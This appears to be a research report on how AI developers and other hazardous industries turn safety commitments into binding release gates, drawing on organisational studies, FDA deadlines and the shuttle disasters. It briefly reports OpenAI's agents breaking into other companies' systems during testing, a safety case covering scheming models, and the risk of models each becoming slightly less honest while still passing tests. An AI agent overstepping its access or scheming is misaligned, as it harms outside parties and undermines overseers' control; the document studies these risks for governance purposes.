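Near misses can therefore make leaders less careful just when they have useful new evidence. Space shuttle managers also faced the temptation to relax after near misses. This is a particular problem for AI, because a dangerous ability may do no damage until someone tries to misuse it. A developer could guard against this by reviewing every release that followed a doubtful result, including those that turned out well, and asking what prevented harm.

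### Changing the question at the gate

Gatekeepers sometimes face a choice where neither yes nor no is a good answer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) faced one during a 12-week role-play, described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Four team members played safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted an AI agent to write the robots' software.

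The team began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the underlying model. It covered scheming, in which a model secretly works towards aims of its own. But the argument relied on Google's oversight of its own internal use. It also addressed harm that reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep any damage below $10 million. Google DeepMind and the reviewers had already identified other weaknesses in the case.

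The team could not justify deployment on this basis, so it limited the agent to product development and added monitoring and ways to shut down affected systems. At the same time, it changed the chief executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence that could support deploying it later.

This is more useful than a plain refusal because it gives the team a list of what is missing. It also needs less proof, since a mistake would waste money instead of injuring someone. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity. An investment decision requires that comparison, so they only partly answered the question they had switched to.

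Escalation is a risk here as well, because each round of investment gives people another reason to finish, as happened at Sony Ericsson. The experiments on real options suggest reducing this risk by stating at the start which result would end the project. The rule "keep investing until the evidence is good enough" doesn't specify such a result, so a determined executive could use it to continue indefinitely.

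The new question is also riskier for a frontier developer than for RobotCorp. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems while OpenAI was still testing the agents, so continuing to develop a model is not always a safe alternative to releasing it. The decision to invest would have to include limits on what the model may do during development.

Barrett and colleagues also propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, listing what they do not understand about the safety case and whether the decision depends on it. The decision-maker would have to explain the case in their own words, predict how it would change if some of the evidence were weaker, and defend it without help from AI. This could stop a chief executive from approving a summary that hides a serious disagreement among experts.

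The team designed such tests, but nobody took them, so there is no evidence yet that they work. Even an able chief executive will have to trust other people on most technical points. Barrett and colleagues leave open how a leader could show that this trust is justified when the leader relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

### From product managers to chief executives

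Most of these experiments used students or managers well below the top of a company. Biyalogorsky and colleagues checked whether this mattered by repeating a control condition from the 1997 study. Of their 20 participants, 12 (60%) dropped the product, compared with 27 of 41 senior managers (66%). This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 20 people in one group, a real gap of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

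The role-play participants also had no investors or employees waiting for the launch, and their careers did not depend on it. Such pressures would probably make it harder for a real executive to stop. But a chief executive also has advisers, a board and more time, and might be much more careful about a possible catastrophe than about a disappointing valve. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

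The evidence is also less precise in AI than in the valve experiment, where an analyst worked out the expected value of each choice and about half the participants still chose the worse one. Nobody can do that calculation reliably for a frontier model. The chance of a catastrophe might be 2% or 0.2%, and in the worked example that difference reverses the decision. Vague evidence leaves more room for early optimism, so the bias could well be stronger in AI. The bias is also harder to prove there, because outsiders can't say with confidence that a particular release was a mistake.

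The largest gap is that none of these experiments gave managers a product that was likely to make money but might kill strangers. The managers should have stopped for their own company's sake, so a clearer view of the facts would have led them to the right choice. An unbiased executive whose company bears a tenth of the harm could still gain by releasing a flagged model. A preset rule or a new decider from the same company would correct the executive's judgement without changing that incentive.

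## Field studies of how organisations adopt safety practices in stages

The managers in these experiments made a few decisions about one product, whereas a company that adopts safety evaluation has to decide again for every model, with new staff and new deadlines. Many organisations that adopt a practice never get it working. Klein and Knight (2005) distinguish adoption, the decision to use something new, from implementation, the period in which people become skilled, consistent and committed in using it. A developer that publishes a safety framework has adopted it, but implementing it can take years.

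### Early and late adopters

Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, studied when 167 American cities between 1880 and 1935 began to hire staff by examination instead of through political connections. Where the state required this reform, cities adopted it quickly, whatever their circumstances. Elsewhere it spread slowly, starting with cities that had a use for it, such as those with large populations or many immigrants, whose votes party bosses relied on. Once the reform had become normal, these characteristics no longer predicted which cities would adopt it. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the late adopters mainly wanted legitimacy, meaning acceptance as properly run cities.

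The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The cities with the greatest need had already adopted the reform, so the remaining ones probably differed less from each other. That would make their adoption harder to predict even if they too had practical reasons for it. Tolbert and Zucker also measured when cities adopted the rules, not how well they followed them.

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, studied what organisations did with a practice after adopting it. They used surveys and records from more than 2,700 American hospitals on total quality management, a method of finding and reducing errors throughout an organisation. Early adopters adapted the method to their own problems and became more efficient, while late adopters took up the standard version and gained legitimacy. The researchers had predicted that hospitals which kept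 more closely to the standard version would be less efficient, and AcaWiki's summary of the paper reports strong support for their overall theory.

Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 of the largest American companies over two decades. Many announced incentive plans that would tie their chief executive's pay to long-term results, then made little or no use of them. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans than late ones. Unused plans were also more common at companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance.

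If AI follows this pattern, the developers that published safety frameworks first should use them more than those that copied the format later or wrote one because a law required it. The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored higher than later signers, which loosely fits this prediction. But late adopters aren't necessarily insincere, since a company that had no dangerous models in 2023 had little reason to write a framework then.

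### Plans that companies announce and don't carry out

Researchers call a gap between formal policy and practice "decoupling". This gap is hard to measure when a policy is vague, so some of the best evidence comes from finance, where records show what companies paid or bought.

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined 197 long-term incentive plans, which pay executives only if the company meets profit targets over several years. Companies never made any awards under 102 of them. Over the two days around the announcement, share prices still rose about 1.9% more than those of similar companies when the company went on to use the plan, and 2.1% more when it didn't. Most of the gain remained about a year later. Among unused plans, the gain was 2.8% when the company explained that the plan would align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders,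 and 1.4% without that explanation.

The unused plans may also have protected chief executives from more serious reforms. Companies that had recently adopted one had less than half the odds of later separating the jobs of chief executive and board chair, which investors wanted because it makes the board more independent. The study adjusted for how much control the board already had, but a chief executive who resisted one reform might have resisted the other anyway. Companies that used their plans had even lower odds of separating the two jobs, so investors may have seen any incentive plan as a partial substitute for a stronger board.

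A safety framework could likewise win trust before anyone knows whether the developer will follow it, and it could persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act. Outsiders would have to compare the framework with the developer's conduct to find out whether that trust was justified, as researchers did with the incentive plans.

Companies can also quietly neglect a promise to buy back shares. A board authorises the company to return cash to shareholders by buying a certain number of its own shares, but the company doesn't have to buy any. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies that adopted hundreds of these plans in the late 1980s, when investors were pressing managers to be more accountable. In an average year, a company with a plan bought 9% of the shares available under it.

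Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example because most directors had joined after the chief executive. They also bought back less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that hadn't followed through, or when the company itself had left an earlier incentive plan unused. Westphal and Zajac think leaders learn from their own and other companies' experience that they can announce a policy without carrying it out. The measured effects were small, though. A typical difference in the chief executive's power was associated with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points from the 9% average, and the largest possible difference in what directly connected companies had done with a fall of about 2 points.

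The 9% figure is also much lower than other estimates. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, reports that companies in earlier studies had completed 62.6% of their announced buybacks after 20 months. He also cites a study in which 27% of companies had bought nothing within four years. It is therefore uncertain how often companies ignored their plans, although all these studies found a substantial gap between announced and actual buybacks.

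A study of more than 7,600 share buyback programmes from 1980 to 2000 found that companies in financial distress were less likely to follow through, according to the Illinois News Bureau. Weak companies may be the most tempted to make empty announcements, but they may also have meant to buy the shares and run out of money. A developer that is falling behind its rivals could likewise publish a sincere safety framework and later find the delays too damaging to accept.

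Simkovic mainly studied what happened when American companies had to report purchases of their own shares. From 2004, they had to disclose in quarterly and annual reports how many shares they had bought each month and how many they could still buy, but they did not have to buy more. He followed 365 buyback programmes announced that year. After 20 months, companies had completed an average of 80.3% of each programme, up from 62.6%.

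This is encouraging for anyone who wants developers to publish what they did as well as what they plan. The comparison is rough because the earlier studies either estimated purchases or relied on companies that volunteered their figures. Such companies are more likely to have kept their word, which would make the real improvement larger than it looks. But market conditions also differed between the periods, and a share purchase is much easier to verify than a careful safety evaluation.

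### Why sincere plans also go unused

Leaders who want a practice to work can still fail to get staff to use it. Klein and Sorra (1996), in *The challenge of innovation implementation*, proposed that consistent, skilled use depends on how well the practice fits staff members' values and on the climate for implementation, which is how far staff believe that the organisation expects, supports and rewards its use.

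Others have since tested their theory. In *Implementing computer technology*, Holahan, Aronson and colleagues studied how 69 schools used computers to teach science and found strong support for the theory. But the causation could partly run the other way, since teachers who find computers useful will probably also feel that their school supports them.

Managers at a frontier developer might expect and support careful testing but give promotions and bonuses to the people who ship models. Evaluators would then run the required tests but have little reason to pursue an odd result that could delay a launch. If a test instead fits poorly with engineers' values, for example because they think a biology test measures nothing real, they may follow the procedure exactly but ignore the results. Improving the test might fix that problem, but adding rewards won't.

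Britain's National Health Service set up trials of total quality management between 1990 and 1994. *An Evaluation of Total Quality Management Projects in the National Health Service* (Joss, 1998) found that only two pilot sites in a large sample had made significant progress. Most sites still did better at structured quality improvement than comparable parts of the health service without the programme, but two commercial companies outperformed them all. A trial can thus produce improvements without the new practices becoming the normal way of working.

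### Four stages for safety evaluation

These studies suggest the four stages below for describing how far a developer has gone with safety evaluation. The stages differ in what happens when a test gives a bad result. They are an interpretation of the research, and nobody has tested them as a scale for AI companies.

| Stage | After a bad result | Signs that the developer is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Evaluators learn from it, but it plays no part in the release decision | One pilot follows another, and nobody sets a date for using the results |
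| Advisory use | Leaders see it before they decide, and may go ahead without giving a reason | Reports arrive after leaders have fixed the launch date, and advice never changes a launch |
| A gate that leaders can override | The release stops unless a named leader overrides the result and records why | Leaders override every bad result, or reinterpret the rule so that they don't have to |
| A gate that leaders cannot override alone | The release stops unless someone independent of them also agrees to it | The independent body approves everything, or hears only the leaders' side |

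To move from trials to advisory use, a developer needs tests that finish before the launch decision and that leaders trust enough to read. It also needs someone whose job is to report the results to leaders. This mostly takes skill and organisation, and leaders give up very little.

Making the results a gate is harder than using them as advice, because a bad result then stops the release by default, and a leader has to decide to continue rather than decide to stop. The developer therefore has to define a bad result in advance, and a leader who overrides one has to take personal responsibility for that decision. Klein and Sorra's theory suggests that staff must also see colleagues rewarded, or at least not punished, for reporting a failure.

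Leaders have the most reason to resist a gate they can't override alone, because it takes power from them. Westphal and Zajac's work on pay and buybacks suggests that powerful chief executives will avoid such a gate if they can. An independent board, an insurer or a regulator could insist on one. The cities Tolbert and Zucker studied adopted reform fastest when the state required it. This is a reason to expect more from turning AI frameworks into law than from persuasion.

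A developer can also move back to an earlier stage. This may happen because a rival launches first, a new chief executive cares less about safety, or the tests become too easy to be informative. Leaders may also find that a rule they accepted when it seemed unlikely to apply would now block their best product. Anthropic moved back in its written commitments when it withdrew its promise to pause, although it added other duties at the same time.

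A company can be at different stages for different decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on releases, while the company's most serious monitoring alarm works as a gate. Anthropic has a gate that its executives can't override alone, but it applies only when their case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing.

A document can't show which stage a developer has reached. If every model passes its tests, an outsider can't tell whether the developer treats the results as advice or as a strict condition for release. Researchers studying share buybacks compared the number of shares that companies bought with the number they had authorised. For AI developers, the equivalent measures would be how many planned tests a developer finished before launch, how many bad results it got, and how often leaders delayed a release or overrode a result. A long record with no delays or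 overrides could mean that the models were safe or that the thresholds were too high to matter, so an outsider would need to see the test results as well.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public lost trust in chemical companies. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a scheme that began in Canada and that the main American trade association adopted in the late 1980s. The association's members had to join the scheme and promise to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals and avoiding accidents. In the early years companies reported on their own progress, and the association didn't require independent checks and did little to punish members who fell short.

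King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, came to pollute less. They used government data on toxic releases from 3,606 American plants between 1987 and 1996, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that a scheme with no penalties attracts companies that want its reputation without doing the work.

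Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found a worse result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the scheme.

The same researchers then found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction.

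Both results could be right. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and gets into the news, and the industry had created the scheme to avoid another Bhopal. Ordinary pollution mostly harms the neighbours and attracts much less attention. Members may therefore have concentrated on preventing explosions and neglected pollution. One of the estimates could also be wrong, because both depend on how well the researchers separated the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't.

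If the difference in incentives explains the results, a voluntary AI scheme should work best against failures that embarrass or damage the developer, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Developers would do less about harms that are hard to trace to a particular model or that fall mainly on people outside the company. A catastrophe caused by someone misusing a model could draw as much attention as a chemical explosion but, like pollution, mainly harm outsiders.

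### INPO and the nuclear operators

American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees studied how INPO worked. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, which gave even well-run companies a strong interest in how the worst ones behaved.

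INPO regularly sent teams to inspect each plant. The teams included experienced staff from other operators, who knew good practice and could recognise an excuse. They watched people at work, checked documents and reported their findings to the company's senior managers. INPO also gave each plant an overall rating.

The ratings got chief executives engaged. At a private annual meeting, INPO's president showed them every company's rating by name. A chief executive could not dismiss a poor rating that everyone in the room had seen the way they could dismiss a technical report that few people would read. The industry's mutual insurer also required its members to belong to INPO and came to use the ratings when setting premiums.

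The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO with its power to fine an operator or shut its plant, which Rees considered essential. An operator that ignored INPO risked more attention from the regulator, which was usually worse than dealing with INPO.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why peer pressure needed the regulator's support. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had failed to fix the problems. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after finding that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then severely criticised the company's senior management, and its top executives soon left.

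INPO differed from early Responsible Care in almost every feature that could make a promise binding. Outsiders inspected each company, its leaders' peers saw the results, poor performance could cost the company money, and a regulator could stop it operating. Of the four stages, INPO by itself was closer to a very persuasive form of advisory use, but with the regulator's backing it came closer to a gate that a company's leaders couldn't override on their own.

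American nuclear plants became more reliable in the 1980s, but it is hard to know how much INPO contributed. Every operator joined, so researchers had no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Rees's study, which draws mainly on interviews and documents, explains how the pressure worked but can't measure its effect, as the chemical studies tried to do.

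An accident at one frontier AI developer could bring strict rules for all of them, as it could for nuclear operators. But when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was founded, most nuclear companies were local monopolies that could pass many of their costs on to customers, so they lost little by teaching each other. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would hesitate to let each other's engineers watch them train a model, so an AI version of INPO would probably need independent inspectors. It would also have to decide whether to publish its ratings. INPO kept its ratings private, which helped operators speak openly but left the public unable to judge whether the system was working.

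### Whether to start small

A developer that begins with a trial gives its evaluators time to find out which tests take too long and which ones models can pass without having the dangerous ability. Staff can also report bad results more freely when nothing depends on the results yet.

A trial can also build support for testing. An engineer who has seen a test catch a real fault is more likely to defend the next test when it might delay a release. If the trial shows that a full round of testing adds ten days to a release, opponents can no longer claim that it would add two months. This fits Holden Karnofsky's view that a safety target works best when the people responsible think they can reach it.

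The danger is that an organisation stops after the first step. Most of the health service pilots improved something and then stalled. A developer's leaders may feel that they have dealt with the problem once their evaluators produce interesting reports, and the evaluators may prefer a comfortable advisory role to a fight over a launch. An early step can also be for show. The unused incentive plans raised share prices as much as the ones that were used and made stronger reform of the board less likely, so leaders had little reason to go further.

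A hospital can reasonably spend two years testing a new way to reduce errors on a ward, but an AI developer may go through several generations of models in that time. A developer that already has a model near a dangerous threshold shouldn't wait until its staff feel ready before making any safety tests binding. It could make the established tests binding from the start and run trials of the new or doubtful ones.

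Where a trial makes sense, the developer can reduce the risk of stalling by publishing in advance when the trial will end and what result would make the test binding. It would then have to report whether that happened, much as companies now report their buybacks. Leaders could still miss the date or change the condition, but they would have to do so publicly.

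## Deadlines, profit and leadership in other hazardous industries

Publishing a deadline can help hold leaders to a safety promise, but most deadlines that executives worry about are for product launches and financial results. Developers have released too few frontier models for anyone to measure how pressure from these deadlines affects safety. Researchers have tried to measure the effects of such pressure in medicine, manufacturing and mining, and inquiries into two space shuttle accidents show how a warning can fail to stop a launch.

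### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, and in return it had to complete nine out of ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for the most important new drugs and 12 months, later cut to 10, for others. If the FDA missed its target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that it needed to pay staff.

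Drug approvals soon bunched up before the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines the timing of 1,034 approvals since 1950. Under the six-month limit, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to a twelfth of its sixth-month level.

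Daniel Carpenter had already studied, with Zucker and Avorn, whether the drugs approved in a hurry were less safe. In the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008, they reported severe safety problems in 14% of drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on an American label.

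The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes, and Carpenter published corrected figures for approvals from 1993 to 2005. The corrected rates were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. The corrected rates amount to about 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 others, so a few errors could change the result considerably.

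In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues examined 337 drugs, controlling for the disease each drug treated, how new it was and how experienced its maker was. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times as high. Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had also replied to the first study, responded in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered clear errors, added factors they thought the study should have included, and found no robust or statistically significant link.

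Their objection is serious because a difficult drug might both keep reviewers busy until the deadline and cause more safety problems later. In that case, the deadline would not be the cause of those problems. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided this difficulty by studying dates unrelated to when a review started. Regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospital stays, life-threatening reactions and deaths.

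The researchers found no sign that the December drugs were harder to review, or that companies had timed their applications to benefit from the rush. They estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). The wide range is a reason not to rely on the estimate. Still, the holiday pattern makes it more likely that hurry itself does some harm, even if the FDA was right about the weaknesses in Carpenter's data.

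FDA reviewers don't profit from a drug's sales, so a deadline may affect judgement even when the people deciding have no money at stake. According to NBER, the researchers' explanation is that people can count a regulator's approvals immediately but learn about side effects only later. AI executives face the same imbalance when they decide whether to delay a model.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines mainly harm the last stage of a review, when the FDA settles the warnings on the label and plans how to manage the remaining risks. If AI releases follow this pattern, a fixed launch date would harm the main capability tests less than the work that follows them, such as repairing weak safeguards and deciding who should get access.

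### Companies that barely meet their forecasts

Companies on the stock market face another deadline every three months, when they report their profits. Investors can react badly to even a small shortfall. eBay's share price fell 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below analysts' forecast.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether trying to meet earnings forecasts puts workers at risk. They matched injury records from American workplaces with the financial results of their parent companies. The data included more than 35,000 records, each for one workplace in one year, from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

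*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) compares injury rates at companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share with rates at companies that missed it or beat it by more. Companies that just reach their target are more likely to have cut costs or pushed staff harder to get there. The median workplace at these companies had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the others. After allowing for other differences, the estimated increase was roughly 12%.

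The data on companies that narrowly met their forecasts are observational, so something else could explain the difference. An unusually busy period might raise both profits and injuries without any manager neglecting safety. Caskey and Ozel did find more injuries where these companies got more output from each employee and where they cut discretionary spending, which includes safety training. But companies don't report safety spending separately, so the evidence that they cut it is indirect.

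The link was weaker where injuries would cost the company more. Among the companies that only just met forecasts, workplaces in states with expensive injury insurance had injury rates 4.8% lower than those in states where it was cheaper. Injury rates were also lower where unions were strong and where companies relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. This pattern supports the idea that managers respond to costs they can see, though union strength and insurance costs also differ between places for many other reasons.

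More attention from headquarters doesn't always help. A 2020 study by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found fewer workplace violations at sites that head office could easily visit. But when managers were under pressure to meet forecasts, those sites had more violations. An executive who follows a project closely may be checking that it is safe or hurrying it along, and an outsider can't tell which from the number of meetings alone.

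It is less clear whether a stock market listing itself makes companies less safe. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in American coal mines got worse under listed owners, mainly in mines where productivity rose most. Safety violations rose sharply when a listed company bought a mine or a mine's owner went public, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (2021).

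*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) reports the opposite for workplaces in general, with fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. Journalists paid more attention to safety at listed companies, and regulators inspected these companies unscheduled more often and imposed larger penalties on them. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones, which suggests that press coverage had helped prevent injuries. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more financial analysts followed.

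These findings can be compatible, because a stock market listing brings both financial targets and public scrutiny. Which of the two affects safety more may depend on how easily outsiders can see the harm. A journalist can count injured workers at a factory much more easily than shortcuts in a remote mine.

### Stock options and product recalls

Boards often pay chief executives partly in stock options, which let them buy shares later at a price set today. Executives can make a lot of money if the share price rises, but they lose only a possible gain if it falls, because they don't have to use the options. Boards use options to encourage executives to take more risks, since those with a lot to lose may otherwise be more cautious than shareholders want.

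Wowak, Mannor and Wowak studied whether stock options also lead to dangerous products. They followed 386 chief executives of FDA-regulated companies, including makers of food, medicines and medical devices, from 2004 to 2011. They measured options as a share of each executive's pay over two years, then counted the company's product recalls in the following year. They counted recalls of products that could kill or seriously injure people and of products that could cause temporary or treatable harm. Morgenson (2015) reported in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* that companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to have a recall and had more of them.

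The researchers think options lead executives to make mistakes by favouring speed and ambition over thoroughness. However, a company whose board wants to pursue risky new products might grant more options and have more recalls even if the options had no effect on the executive. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

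*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) found that the link was weaker among long-serving executives and almost absent among founders. It suggests that founders care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. Founders also tend to own many shares already, so they have more to lose.

Together, the earnings and options studies suggest a hypothesis about AI developers that are publicly listed, such as Anthropic, or plan to be, such as OpenAI. These companies may be most tempted to cut evaluation when they are close to missing a forecast, and when their executives will gain much more from a successful launch than they will lose from a failed one. OpenAI's spending on computing power to monitor its models, for example, could be cut for a quarter without customers noticing.

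Dario Amodei and Sam Altman co-founded their companies, so going by the options study, the problem should be smaller under them than under a hired successor. That isn't much protection if other senior people make many of the decisions that affect testing. Private developers also promise growth to their investors, so going public may change the timing of the pressure more than the amount.

Boards have been replacing options with restricted shares, which executives receive only if they stay for a set period or meet other conditions. An executive who owns shares does lose money when the price falls. But neither kind of pay makes an executive lose money over harm to strangers that doesn't affect the share price, and that could be most of the harm from a misused model.

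### The night before the Challenger launch

A presidential commission reconstructed the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger almost minute by minute, and its account can show how pressure changes a particular decision, which statistics can't. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, asked NASA not to launch the next morning.

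Thiokol's engineers were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the boosters. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap, and the forecast was for freezing weather. Roger Boisjoly, one of them, had seen evidence of gas leaking past a seal after the coldest launch so far, when the joint was at 53°F (12°C). On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended delaying the launch until it was at least that warm.

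NASA's booster managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. The most senior manager in the room, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to launch and did not ask the engineers for their view.

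Joseph Kilminster, another of the four, told NASA about the new recommendation, and NASA asked for it in writing. Kilminster signed it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. The NASA officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

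The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. NASA would not launch without the contractor's agreement, so its managers pressed Thiokol to agree, and the requirement was formally met. Giving someone a veto helps less if their employer depends on the people who want to go ahead.

The burden of proof had also moved. A contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but Boisjoly told the commission that this time the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. They couldn't, partly because nobody had properly tested the seals at such low temperatures. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it treats a missing test result as permission to release a model.

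The engineers could have presented the evidence better. They discussed only the flights with damaged seals, and among those, temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission looked at every flight and found damaged seals on three of the 20 launched at 66°F or warmer and on all four launched at 63°F or colder. Thiokol already had the data for this comparison, which might have helped the engineers persuade someone. But the flaw in their presentation does not excuse the managers, who knew that the launch would be far colder than any they had tried before.

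### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the documents and interviews from the accident. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, and that the meaning of "acceptable" had changed over several years. Many people had thought instead that the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

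According to the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the shuttle's O-rings, but it did on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the seal had enough rubber to spare, and accepted the risk. They treated similar damage on later flights as normal, and when it got worse, they compared it with the last damage they had accepted instead of with the design. By 1986 people were arguing about whether cold weather would make the erosion too severe.

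Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance". People depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Experiments on near misses found a similar tendency in individuals, but at NASA, official reviews gave each departure a technical justification, and none looked reckless to the people making it.

Vaughan accepted that schedules mattered, but thought staff had got so used to production pressure that they no longer noticed it affecting their choices. The commission put more weight on the pressure that NASA's managers applied that night, and the record of the conference call supports this view. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. Punishing managers may deter a deliberate gamble, but to catch a slow change in standards, someone has to compare the latest decision with the original rule.

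OpenAI's standards could drift in the same way, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra with a fault similar to one that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. If it tests later models only against GPT-6.2 Astra, each one could be a little less honest than the last and still pass.

### Columbia

NASA lost another shuttle 17 years later. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests. The damaged wing failed as Columbia was returning to Earth on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

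The accident board reported that August and found many of the same faults as before. NASA's requirements prohibited the tank from shedding foam that could damage the shuttle, but foam had come off on many flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers again felt they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, and they could not do so without the images they had asked for.

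The board also found that the schedule had begun to influence managers' decisions. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and its headquarters gave managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. When a large piece of foam fell from the tank on a flight in October 2002, managers did not classify this as a serious anomaly. Doing so could have delayed later flights.

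The shuttle programme funded many of the NASA safety staff who were supposed to check it. They said little during the mission about the damage to the wing. The board recommended that NASA's head office pay for and direct the shuttle's safety organisation. It also wanted a separate engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to approve any exception to technical requirements.

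NASA opened an independent engineering centre in 2003 and gave engineers and safety officers outside the shuttle programme formal authority over technical standards. Shuttles flew again in July 2005, but the first flight also lost a large piece of foam, so NASA grounded them for another year.

The new arrangement faced a difficult test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both voted against the next launch because foam might still come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials accepted his decision for that reason, and the flight went well.

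A safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right, just as earlier safe flights had not proved that the foam was harmless. But the process was much better than in 1986, because the objection reached the person in charge and he made the decision publicly. AI developers could copy this without giving anyone a veto, by requiring a chief executive who overrules the safety staff to explain the decision in public.

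### Training, pay and signatures

Zohar (2014) describes how employees learn which behaviour their organisation will probably reward, partly by seeing whether leaders put safety or production first when the two conflict.

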